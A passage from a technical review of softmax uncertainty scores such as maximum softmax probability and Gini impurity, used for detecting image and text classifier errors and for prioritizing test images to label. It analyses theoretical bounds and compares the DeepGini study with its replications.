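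Chow's rule sets the threshold from the losses assigned to wrong and withheld answers. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a withheld answer has a loss of t, accepting an answer has an expected loss of r, the probability that it is wrong. The operator should therefore accept it when r is at most t. If the softmax probabilities are exact, r equals 1 − MSP, so the rule accepts answers with an MSP of at least 1 − t.

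Granese and colleagues reach the same kind of rule by imagining an oracle that knows how images are distributed among the classifier's errors and among its right answers. The oracle rejects an answer when the image is more than γ times as likely among the errors as among the right answers. By Bayes' theorem, this happens when

r/(1 − r) > γ × e/(1 − e)

where e is the classifier's error rate. The left side rises with r, so the oracle is also applying a threshold to r. With γ = 1, it rejects every answer whose chance of error is above the classifier's average. Granese and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the sum of two rates, the share of right answers rejected and the share of errors accepted.

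Even the oracle makes mistakes. Suppose r is 0.1 for half of the images and 0.4 for the other half, so that e is 0.25. With γ = 1, the oracle rejects the harder half, which contains 40% of the right answers, and accepts the easier half, which contains 20% of the errors. Ranking by r gives an AUROC of only 0.70, and no score computed from the images can do better, because there is no way to tell from a hard image whether it is one of the 40% that the classifier gets wrong.

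MSP gives the best ranking if u rises whenever r does, even if the probabilities are not exact. Calibration does not guarantee a good ranking, because the calibrated classifier that reports 0.8 for every image gives them all the same score.

### Gini as the error rate of a random labeller

The Gini score equals the error rate of a labeller that draws labels at random from the classifier's output probabilities pᵢ, when those match the true class probabilities qᵢ. Otherwise, the labeller's error rate is 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ, which can be very different from the Gini score. If a classifier gives 0.99 to the wrong class and 0.01 to the right one, the random labeller is wrong 99% of the time, but the Gini score is only about 0.02.

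In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) studied a real classifier that behaves like the random labeller. It gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. When the training set is large enough, the two images have almost the same true class probabilities q, so their labels are effectively two independent random draws from q. The labels differ with probability 1 − Σ qᵢ², which is the Gini score of the true probabilities.

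The average of this Gini score over all images is therefore the error rate R of the nearest-neighbour classifier with unlimited data. The average of u is R*, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. Cover and Hart proved that

R* ≤ R ≤ R* × (2 − R* × C/(C − 1))

The upper limit follows from averaging the single-image bound G ≤ 2u − u² × C/(C − 1) over all images, because the average of u² is never less than the square of the average of u. With ten classes and a lowest possible error rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong at most 9.7% of the time. Copying a single neighbour's label at most doubles the lowest possible error rate. Gini can therefore be interpreted as the error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier, but a tester or operator wants to know about a network that answers with its most probable class.

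Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, generalize the two-draw idea by giving each pair of classes a distance and using the average distance between two labels drawn from the output as the uncertainty score. Gini is the special case in which all pairs of different classes have a distance of 1. They object that Gini and entropy are very low for overconfident answers, even wrong ones, and that both ignore which classes are involved. Their method learns the distances from examples of right and wrong answers, so a little probability on a frequently confused class can raise the score more than the same amount on an unrelated one. This can change the ranking of confident answers, but the score can't exceed the largest distance times the Gini score, so it also goes to zero as the MSP approaches 1.

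### DOCTOR's bounds on the chance of error

Since r is unknown in practice, Granese and colleagues looked for limits on it that use the classifier's output. Write g for the sum of the squared class probabilities, so that the Gini score is 1 − g. Their Proposition 3.2 is

1 − √g − D ≤ r ≤ 1 − g + D, where D = 2√(2 KL(q‖p))

The proof first compares r with u. The difference between them equals the difference between p_k and q_k, the output and true probabilities of the predicted class. Pinsker's inequality limits how large this difference can be for a given KL divergence. The proof then replaces u with the Gini expressions, because u always lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g.

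For the cat photograph with output 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, g is 0.503. If the output matches the true probabilities, D is zero and the chance of error, r, must lie between 0.29 and 0.50. In this case u gives its exact value, 0.34. If the true probabilities are instead 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nat, but D is 0.28 and the limits widen to 0.01 and 0.78. The actual chance of error is then 0.40.

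When KL is 1/8 nat or more, D is at least 1. The lower limit is then at or below 0 and the upper limit at or above 1, whatever the output, so the bound gives no information. For an image that certainly belongs to one class, KL is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class. It is below 1/8 only if that probability is above 0.88, in which case the classifier's answer is right. The bound therefore gives no information for any wrong answer to an image with a certain label. For example, if a classifier makes a confident mistake and gives the true class a probability of 0.005, KL is 5.3 nats and D is about 6.5, although r can't be more than 1.

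Granese and colleagues expect D to be small for most images if the classifier generalizes well, because the average KL can't exceed the average cross-entropy on new images. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with a KL of at least 1/8 nat is then at most eight times the average cross-entropy. This guarantee is weak because a wrong answer gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. A classifier with 5% errors, like the one they used on CIFAR-10, must therefore have an average cross-entropy of at least 0.035, so the guarantee can't rule out an empty bound on 28% of the images.

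Part of the weakness comes from the derivation. Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter result

u − √(KL/2) ≤ r ≤ u + √(KL/2)

in which the margin is a quarter of D. For the mismatched cat photograph, the limits are 0.27 and 0.41. This version becomes empty at 2 nats at the latest, so it doesn't help with confident mistakes either.

The tighter version is centred on one minus MSP, and the proof uses the Gini expressions only as looser substitutes for that quantity. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer Gini to MSP. Any advantage of Gini would have to come from how real outputs differ from the true probabilities, and Granese and colleagues base their own argument for Gini on their experiments.

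### Inputs far from the training data

The best-known theoretical result about misplaced confidence concerns networks built with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant:

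z = Vx + a

Each row of the matrix V belongs to one class. Hein and colleagues assume that V has no two identical rows in any region. They prove that, for almost every input x, scaling x by a factor α makes the MSP tend to 1 as α grows.

In the proof, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. There, each logit changes linearly with α, at a rate set by x and that class's row of V. For almost every x, one class has a higher rate than all the others, so its lead over them grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

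The condition on V is mild. Two identical rows would mean that two classes' logits rise and fall together throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the problem, because the top logit's lead over the others still grows without limit after division by T. Gini, entropy and the margin score fail in the same way.

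However, pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much this limit matters, they scaled up random noise until a network gave it 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they forced the pixel values back into the range 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of these images still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images can therefore produce the same kind of overconfidence, but these images were noise, which cameras rarely produce in normal use.

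Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the argument to inputs with one extreme value, such as an unusual measurement in a patient's record. They prove, again under mild conditions, that MSP and entropy settle at a fixed level as the value grows, as do several scores that combine the outputs of many networks. The level need not be zero, but beyond some point a more extreme value no longer produces more uncertainty.

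One reply is to stop treating the network's weights as exactly known. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the weights a Gaussian distribution and average the output over it. For two classes and under a standard approximation, the confidence depends on

mean logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the logit)

Far from the data, a Bayesian ReLU network's mean logit and the logit's standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 1. This holds even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution. The confidence can still be high, tending to 0.998 if the mean grows four times as fast as the standard deviation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledge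 that such networks can remain overconfident far from the data. They add a component that makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, and the confidence then falls to its minimum.

The theorem may not apply to newer architectures. Vision transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each input, so their logits are not piecewise linear in the pixels. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single layer-normalization step keeps a network's expected output bounded however extreme the input is. Their result covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, so it doesn't cover classifiers' confidence. Bounded logits can also be large enough to produce very high confidence. For example, the MSP of Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer rounded to 1 at 32-bit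 precision for most CIFAR-10 images.

Experiments with more natural changes often show the opposite of what the theorem might suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets with changes such as added noise, or drawings in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of networks trained with cross-entropy moved towards the overall class frequencies, which usually means less confidence. They found that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller values in the later layers, so the constants that the network adds at each layer dominate the result. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since multiplying an input by a huge factor makes those values larger. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to deceive the network.

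Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, also conclude that extrapolation is not the main reason softmax confidence fails on unfamiliar data. They attribute more of the failures to overlap in the last layer, where the network represents unfamiliar inputs much like training images. This explanation seems more relevant to everyday errors, because ordinary test images are not far from the training data in Hein and colleagues' sense. A network can also be very confident and wrong on ordinary test images. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, report a confidence of 0.998 in a wrong answer on CIFAR-100.

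### Splitting the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot ask why real classifiers fall short of an ideal ordering, which would accept every right answer before the first error. At coverage c, a classifier with accuracy a would then have an accuracy of 1 on its accepted answers as long as c ≤ a, and a/c beyond that. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the accuracy actually achieved, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They name five sources:

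| Source | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some accepted images are ambiguous, so even the best classifier would get some of them wrong |
| Approximation error | The classifier is worse than the best possible one on the accepted images |
| Ranking error | Accepting the images with the lowest r would have given higher accuracy |
| Statistical noise | A finite test set gives an imprecise estimate |
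| Optimization and shift | Training stopped short of the best weights, or the images have changed |

Rabanser and Papernot present a theorem that the gap never exceeds the sum of these terms, and they recommend the sum as an error budget. The theorem is false under their definitions of the terms. Suppose a classifier always answers "cat", half of the images are cats with probability 0.6, and the other half are certainly dogs. Its accuracy is 30%. If the system accepts 30% of the images, all of them dogs, every accepted answer is wrong. The ideal accuracy at that coverage is 1, so the gap is 1.

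The Bayes noise is zero, because the accepted images are certainly dogs. With "cat" as the formula's base class, the approximation term is the difference between the chance that the answer is right and the chance that the image is a cat. These chances are equal whenever the answer is "cat", so this term is also zero. The ranking term is 0.6, the accuracy the system would have had on the best 30% of images. With unlimited test data and no shift, the terms add up to 0.6, which is less than the gap.

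If the approximation term measured the shortfall from the best possible classifier, as its name suggests, the inequality would hold but add little information. That term and the Bayes noise would add up to the entire error rate among the accepted answers, which the gap can't exceed anyway. The five sources are still a sensible list of what can go wrong, but their sum does not reliably account for the size of the gap.

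An intermediate line of Rabanser and Papernot's proof contains an exact split into two parts:

gap = (ideal accuracy − best accuracy from ranking by r) + (best accuracy from ranking by r − achieved accuracy)

The left bracket is the loss that remains even when images are ranked by their true chance of error. The right bracket is the ranking regret, the loss from accepting the wrong images. In the earlier example, where r is 0.1 for half of the images and 0.4 for the rest, the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 1, and ranking by r gives 0.9. A random score gives 0.75, so its gap of 0.25 consists of 0.10 that no score can remove and 0.15 of ranking regret.

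For a given classifier, switching between MSP, Gini, entropy and margin can change only the ranking regret. If every image clearly belongs to one class, r is either 0 or 1, ranking by r is perfect, and the whole gap is ranking regret. A confident mistake on a clear photograph therefore counts entirely as a ranking failure. A better score could in principle detect it, but the output probabilities might not contain the information needed to do so.

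Rabanser and Papernot's experiments vary one cause at a time. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve than a small one. But excess AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises, even for a random score, so this doesn't prove that the larger networks' scores ranked answers better. Rabanser and Papernot also used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and the curves were lower for images whose labels disagreed most.

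Ranking regret is hard to measure directly because r is unknown, but a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors can help estimate it. If that model ranks the answers better than MSP does, the improvement in accuracy at a given coverage is a minimum estimate of the regret. Rabanser and Papernot connect this test to a stronger form of calibration that must hold within many subgroups of images. They found that confidence reliably predicted a classifier's own errors only when the outputs of five networks were averaged or when a network was trained by a method that revises doubtful labels. Ordinary MSP failed the test with or without temperature scaling.

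## Experiments on choosing which test images to label

To compare the scores, researchers take images with known labels, hide the labels, sort the images by a score and record how early the classifier's errors appear. In these experiments, sorting by any of the four softmax scores reveals errors much faster than random selection, and the results are nearly the same for all four. Researchers disagree about whether methods that require more computation do better, and about how much the errors found this way help improve the classifier.

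### The DeepGini study

Feng and colleagues presented DeepGini at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2020. They tested it on four image sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of clothing pictures and SVHN's house numbers), with two networks for each. The methods they compared it with all used values computed inside the network.

Most of the competing methods used forms of neuron coverage. In the simplest form, an image covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold. Other forms record which part of the neuron's usual range the output falls in, or whether it falls outside that range. The remaining methods used surprise adequacy, which measures how much the network's internal values for an image differ from those for the training images. Feng and colleagues divided this measure into 1,000 intervals and counted how many a set of images reached, which is called surprise coverage. With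 either kind of coverage, a tester can choose images in order of how much each covers, or repeatedly choose the image that adds the most new coverage.

Feng and colleagues used Gini impurity to order the 10,000 MNIST test images for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The ordering took 0.45 seconds and had a rescaled APFD of 0.984, compared with the roughly 0.5 that random ordering would score. The next-best methods, two versions of surprise coverage, scored 0.658. One form of neuron coverage took more than nine hours and scored 0.599.

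The result for Gini has held up, but the methods it was compared with could have been stronger. Seven of the eight settings of three neuron-coverage criteria scored between 0.637 and 0.639, which suggests that most images tied and that the program left them in nearly the same order each time. Another criterion, top-k neuron coverage, scored 0.023, but it stops distinguishing images after about the first 1%, so its score probably reflects how the program ordered the rest. Reversing that ordering would give 0.977, almost as good as Gini.

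### The replication by Weiss and Tonella

Weiss and Tonella repeated the study with their own code, written without consulting the original to avoid copying any bugs. They compared 39 methods: DeepGini, 24 kinds of neuron coverage, 10 kinds of surprise and 4 other uncertainty scores. Because randomness in training can affect the results, they trained 100 networks for each dataset. They kept MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, and replaced SVHN with the two-class film reviews.

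Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a mixed one, which added corrupted versions of the inputs. Images were corrupted with, for example, noise, blur or altered brightness, and reviews with typing errors and wrong automatic corrections. The table gives the average APFD in percent. "Surprise" is the distance-based version, without the division into intervals.

| Test set | Gini | One minus MSP | Margin | Entropy | Dropout | Surprise | AUROC of Gini |
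|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.22 | 98.22 | 98.21 | 98.20 | 97.35 | 92.48 | 99 |
| MNIST, mixed | 87.80 | 88.09 | 88.61 | 87.27 | 90.59 | 69.73 | 90 |
| Clothing | 86.35 | 86.42 | 86.28 | 86.03 | 83.71 | 76.71 | 90 |
| Clothing, mixed | 72.36 | 72.26 | 71.80 | 72.47 | 73.07 | 71.48 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.89 | 70.81 | 70.55 | 70.97 | n/a | 61.17 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 68.90 | 68.79 | 68.47 | 69.03 | n/a | 57.93 | 79 |
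| Reviews | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 | 60.38 | 66.20 | 78 |
| Reviews, mixed | 68.93 | 68.93 | 68.93 | 68.93 | 56.56 | 65.18 | 74 |

The last column converts Gini's APFD to AUROC. Weiss and Tonella call APFD a standard measure and mention no rescaling, so their values are most likely unscaled, unlike those of Feng and colleagues. If Weiss and Tonella did rescale, their APFD values are already AUROCs. The conversion is approximate because it uses the accuracies they list for the networks before retraining.

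Converting APFD to AUROC narrows the gap between Gini's results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Its APFD is 71% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST, partly because the CIFAR-10 networks got about 31% of the images wrong, which limits APFD to about 85%. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 80%, still well below the 99% on MNIST.

The four softmax scores differ by at most 1.4 points on any test set, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant differences among them. The scores tie exactly on the reviews because they all rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes. *RiskBlend* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, similarly notes that with two classes, Gini impurity ranks inputs only by their distance from the decision boundary, where both classes are equally probable.

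On all six image sets, Gini's value lies between those of entropy and MSP or equals one of them, which fits its position between the two in the Rényi family. MSP does slightly better than entropy on both MNIST sets and the ordinary clothing pictures, and entropy does slightly better on the other three. There is therefore no consistent reason to choose Gini, and a tester who uses only the largest probability loses almost nothing.

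Monte Carlo dropout beat the softmax scores on the mixed MNIST and clothing sets but did worse on the ordinary ones and much worse on the reviews. Distance-based surprise scored 92.48% on MNIST, while surprise coverage reached roughly 65% in both studies, so much of the useful information was lost by using intervals. Even without intervals, surprise did worse than the softmax scores on every test set, and it took 1,060 seconds on MNIST, compared with about one second for the softmax scores.

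In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran an independent check on five image sets, including 43 kinds of traffic sign and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used each method to select 10% of the images for labelling, then divided the number of errors found by the most that could be found in a selection of that size. The average score over ten networks was 0.70 for MSP, 0.69 for Gini, 0.64 for dropout, 0.61 for distance-based surprise and 0.14 for random selection. The Gini and MSP scores never differed by more than 0.02, even with 100 classes, where their rankings can differ most.

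### A conflicting result for surprise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, using 22 classification settings with handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps. They tested budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. On average, distance-based surprise found 105 errors per 125 labels, compared with 59 for Gini, 59 for entropy and about 16 for random selection. They recommend surprise for finding errors in classifiers.

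Part of the difference may come from the small budgets. When a classifier is almost evenly split between two classes and its probabilities are accurate, its answer is wrong about half the time. The top of a list ranked by Gini impurity contains many such cases, so only about half of the first labels reveal errors. Another method could find more errors in the first 200 labels and still be worse over the whole list, because 200 labels are less than 1% of the 25,000 reviews and hardly affect APFD.

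However, the results for surprise on the reviews are almost too good. Between 93% and 99% of the ordinary reviews it selected were misclassified. Because there are only two classes, reversing the classifier's answers on these reviews would correct nearly all of them. If these figures are right, the network is almost always wrong on reviews that a comparison with its own training data can identify.

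One possible explanation is that the calculation used the wrong labels. Distance-based surprise compares a test input's distance to training examples of the same class with its distance to those of another class. "The same class" must mean the predicted class, since the true one is unknown before labelling. If the program used the true class instead, errors would stand out in just this way. Zhang and colleagues say only that they compare same-class and different-class neighbours, which fits either reading. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results of Weiss and Tonella and of Hu and colleagues are safer to rely on for images.

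### Adversarial images as a biased test

Feng and colleagues also tested ordinary images mixed with adversarial ones, which an attacker alters slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, they added 39,705 adversarial images to the 10,000 originals, and Gini's score rose from 0.984 to 0.991.

Weiss and Tonella object that adversarial images give softmax scores an unfair advantage. Many attacks search for the smallest change that produces an error. They shift probability from the right class to a wrong one until the wrong one is just ahead, so the right class still has a high probability. Gini, entropy, margin and MSP detect this spread of probability over two or more classes. Methods that use the network's internals don't have this advantage. Adversarial images are also unlike the inputs a classifier usually receives, so Weiss and Tonella used corrupted images instead.

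The argument holds for attacks that stop once the predicted class changes. An attack that continues further can produce a confident mistake, which all four scores rank as safe. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial inputs with three attacks and mixed them half and half with ordinary ones. On MNIST, 118 of the 125 inputs chosen with Gini were errors, compared with 61 for random selection. On Android apps, only 40 of the inputs chosen with Gini were errors, compared with 66 for a simple form of neuron coverage. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the app classifier's reported accuracy in this setting is 57%, yet only about 9% of the apps in the random sample were errors. But the result shows that adversarial inputs do not always favour softmax scores.

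The bias also explains less of DeepGini's original success than Weiss and Tonella suggest. They compare its APFD of over 98% with adversarial images to the 87.80% they measured on mixed MNIST. But Feng and colleagues obtained 98.4% without adversarial images, and Weiss and Tonella measured 98.22% on ordinary MNIST. APFD fell to 87.80% mainly because errors are harder to find among corrupted images. The larger number of errors also lowers the highest possible APFD, so the fall of about ten points in APFD is only about eight in AUROC.

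### Improving the classifier by retraining

Testers often add the newly labelled images to the training set and retrain the network. An image that reveals a fault is not always useful for retraining. For instance, if the network misclassifies an image because it is too blurred to recognise, training on that image may not help the network classify others.

Feng and colleagues tested retraining only on adversarial images. They split these in half, added the top-ranked 10% of one half to the training data, and measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy was 0.96 with Gini and between 0.83 and 0.85 with the coverage methods. They did not compare these methods with random selection. The networks misclassified all of these images before retraining, so every method selected only errors. The experiment therefore shows that retraining on some errors improves accuracy more than retraining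 on others, but it can't show whether selecting misclassified images is better than selecting correctly classified ones.

Weiss and Tonella added the missing comparison. They selected images from one half of each test set, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other half. The last two columns of the table give the gain over random selection, in percentage points.

| Test set | Accuracy before (%) | After random selection (%) | Gini | One minus MSP |
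|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15 | 99.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, mixed | 93.68 | 95.52 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Clothing | 90.15 | 90.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Clothing, mixed | 72.17 | 75.20 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.16 | 69.42 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 64.74 | 65.66 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Reviews | 83.72 | 83.95 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Reviews, mixed | 80.28 | 81.45 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

On the ordinary test sets, the gains are hardly distinguishable from chance. The reviews have two classes, so all four softmax scores select the same reviews and their gains should be equal. But chance makes them range from 0.17 to 0.29 points on the ordinary reviews. This 0.12-point spread is as large as Gini's gain on the clothing pictures. The gains are clearer on the mixed image sets, where random selection improves accuracy by 0.9 to 3.0 points and selecting by Gini increases that improvement by roughly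 half.

Hu and colleagues found a much larger benefit. Averaged over their ten networks, retraining raised accuracy by 4.0 points with Gini, 3.9 with MSP and 1.6 with random selection. For one CIFAR-100 network, Gini raised accuracy by 8.8 points and random selection by 0.7. They trained for only a few more rounds on the old and new data together, and repeated each experiment five times. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the network and the retraining method.

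Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary MNIST. For their three networks, random selection raised accuracy by 3.94, 2.60 and 0.96 points, while Gini raised it by 3.41, 2.04 and 0.45. However, they measured accuracy on the test images left over after selection, which puts any method that finds many errors at a disadvantage. The third network, for instance, got 132 of 10,000 images wrong. Gini removed about 51 of these errors on average, so even perfect retraining could have raised accuracy on the rest by only about 0.8 points. Random selection left nearly all the errors in place, so retraining could have raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Weiss and Tonella avoided this problem by using separate halves.

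Their results contain another sign that retraining is noisy. On one set of Android apps, which again has only two classes, Gini and entropy found the same number of errors, as expected. But accuracy rose by 5.71 points with Gini and 3.45 with entropy, so differences of two points between methods in this study may be noise.

Some researchers retrain a network to make it more robust, meaning harder for an attacker to fool. *RobOT* (2021) selects images with a measure designed for this purpose and compares the result with selecting the same number by Gini. Its selections produced more robust networks in every case and, on average, improved robustness by 50.65% more than DeepGini's. When the goal is robustness, the most uncertain images are therefore not necessarily the best ones to add.

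### Many errors, few different faults

Gini scores each image without regard to the images already chosen. If a classifier confuses one style of 4 with 9, the top of the list may contain fifty such digits, even though the first few would be enough to reveal the problem.

Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters to estimate how many different faults each method found. To check whether the clusters represent separate problems, they retrained networks on most of the errors in a single cluster. On MNIST, this raised accuracy by 67 points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on the other clusters, so the clusters are partly distinct.

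| Method | Errors, MNIST | Clusters, MNIST | Errors, reviews | Clusters, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.75 | 1.5 | 21.25 | 4.0 |
| Gini | 68.75 | 12.75 | 68.5 | 2.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 7.0 | 1.75 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Gini with random selection (DAT) | 3.25 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 7.5 |

The numbers are averages over the four budgets for one network on each dataset. Geometric diversity chooses images that differ as much as possible from one another. DAT uses Gini for inputs that resemble the training data and chooses the others at random.

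The objection is justified for the reviews, where Gini found more than three times as many errors as random selection but only half as many clusters. On MNIST, Gini found far more of both. Selecting for diversity alone found hardly more errors than random selection, because the classifier gets most images in a varied sample right. Diversity therefore seems useful only in combination with a score that finds errors. The cluster counts may be unreliable. In one setting with Android apps, the reported averages for random selection are 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters, which is impossible if each cluster contains errors from that selection.

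Several methods try to combine the two aims. *DeepGD* (2023) selects tests for several objectives at once without looking inside the network, and warns that output uncertainty is unreliable if the network is poorly trained. Multiple-boundary clustering groups images by their two most probable classes and takes the least certain images evenly from each group. Hu and colleagues found that it came close to Gini on MNIST but scored 0.15 on one CIFAR-100 network, where Gini scored 0.63. The 100 classes form 9,900 ordered pairs, many more than the number of images that can be labelled, so the choice becomes almost random. Adaptive test selection selects for variety in the three largest probabilities. Its average of 0.67 was close to Gini's 0.69, but it took well over an hour to rank the CIFAR-100 images, while MSP took less than five seconds.

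Other methods learn from labelled examples which images a network is likely to get wrong. TestRank, published in 2021, combines the logits with a graph that links each image to similar ones, some of them already labelled. PRIMA makes small changes to the image and the network, records how often the answer changes, and trains a ranking model on the results. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, PRIMA averaged 0.55 and TestRank 0.25, with TestRank last or second to last on nine of the ten networks. Hu and colleagues adapted the original programs to their own setting, so better tuning might help, but learned methods do not always beat MSP.

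### Uncertain right answers and confident errors

Hu and colleagues also made images for which uncertainty should predict errors poorly. They used a search program to alter test images until the classifier was either right but very uncertain or wrong but confident. They then added some of these images to the ordinary test set, matching the number of images that could be labeled.

| Test set | Random | Gini | One minus MSP | PRIMA | Adaptive selection |
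|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| With uncertain right answers | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| With confident errors | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The uncertain but correctly classified images made Gini no better than random selection and MSP worse. The journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), again gives the largest drop as 86.85%, for MSP. But the design almost guarantees this outcome. For the ten-class sets, the search kept only images on which the largest probability was at most 0.5 and the top two were within 0.01 of each other. These images rank first for labeling, and there are enough of them to use up the entire budget. The search also discarded every image that the classifier got wrong, although in ordinary use many images with such close ties would be errors. The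 experiment shows how badly selection can do on a deliberately bad collection of images, but it doesn't estimate how much of the budget is usually wasted.

PRIMA performed better, probably because the classifier's prediction often stayed the same when PRIMA altered these images again. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses a related idea to avoid labeling images that the network classifies correctly but with uncertainty. It compares the network's predictions at several saved stages of training and prioritizes images on which they vary.

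A more basic limitation is that Gini and MSP found practically none of the confident errors on any of the ten networks. For most datasets, these were wrong answers to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.95. Random selection found about 9% of them, as expected with labels for about a tenth of the images. TestRank averaged 14%, mainly because it found 87% on one network. Distance-based surprise, which does not use the output probabilities directly, did no better than random selection.

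*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) recommends ordering the whole test set rather than selecting part of it, because selection discards images that seem to have little value. Ordering helps with confident errors only if there are enough labels to reach the end of the list. A tester can instead use some of the labels on random images, which will include a few confident errors if they are common. Random images are also needed to estimate the classifier's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a random sample differed from the true value by about 2 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the images chosen by Gini impurity was off by 36 points.

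## Experiments on detecting errors in ordinary test images

When test images come from the same source as the training images, softmax scores usually separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of roughly 80 to 95%. The Gini score and MSP perform almost identically. The larger advantages that some papers report for Gini come mostly from how the researchers calculated AUROC, or from extra steps such as altering the image or changing the softmax temperature.

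### The first experiments with MSP

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small, fully connected network on MNIST and a 40-layer convolutional network on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows, in percent, how well MSP separated wrong answers from right ones on the test images.

| Images | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Average MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
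| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |

AUROC fell as the error rate rose. The wrong answers on CIFAR-100 had the lowest average confidence of the three sets, but they were the hardest to tell apart from right answers, which implies that the right answers had lower confidence too.

The same test on text classifiers, which sorted film reviews and news stories or labelled parts of speech, gave AUROCs between 82% and 96%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence between the output and the uniform distribution over the classes. This equals ln C minus the entropy, so it ranks images the same way as the entropy score. Its results were close to those of MSP.

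### DOCTOR's case for using every probability

Granese and colleagues argue that MSP discards potentially useful information because it uses only one of the class probabilities. Since real outputs are not exact, how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes might help predict errors.

Gini can use this information without any labelled errors, which is an advantage because an accurate classifier often makes too few errors to train a separate detector. However, DOCTOR's bounds on the chance of error don't favour Gini over MSP, so the argument for preferring Gini depends on the experiments.

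For these experiments, Granese and colleagues used networks that others had trained, including one for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives their results with the images and softmax temperature unchanged. The last two columns show the percentage of correct predictions rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of the errors.

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, Gini | AUROC, MSP | Rejected, Gini | Rejected, MSP |
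|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 63 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| SVHN | 96 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 38.6 | 38.6 |

Gini impurity outperforms softmax uncertainty by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and the two scores tie on the other sets. Catching nearly all the errors with either score requires withholding many answers. On CIFAR-100, an operator would have to withhold about 53% of all answers to catch 95% of the errors.

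### Differences between scores that must tie

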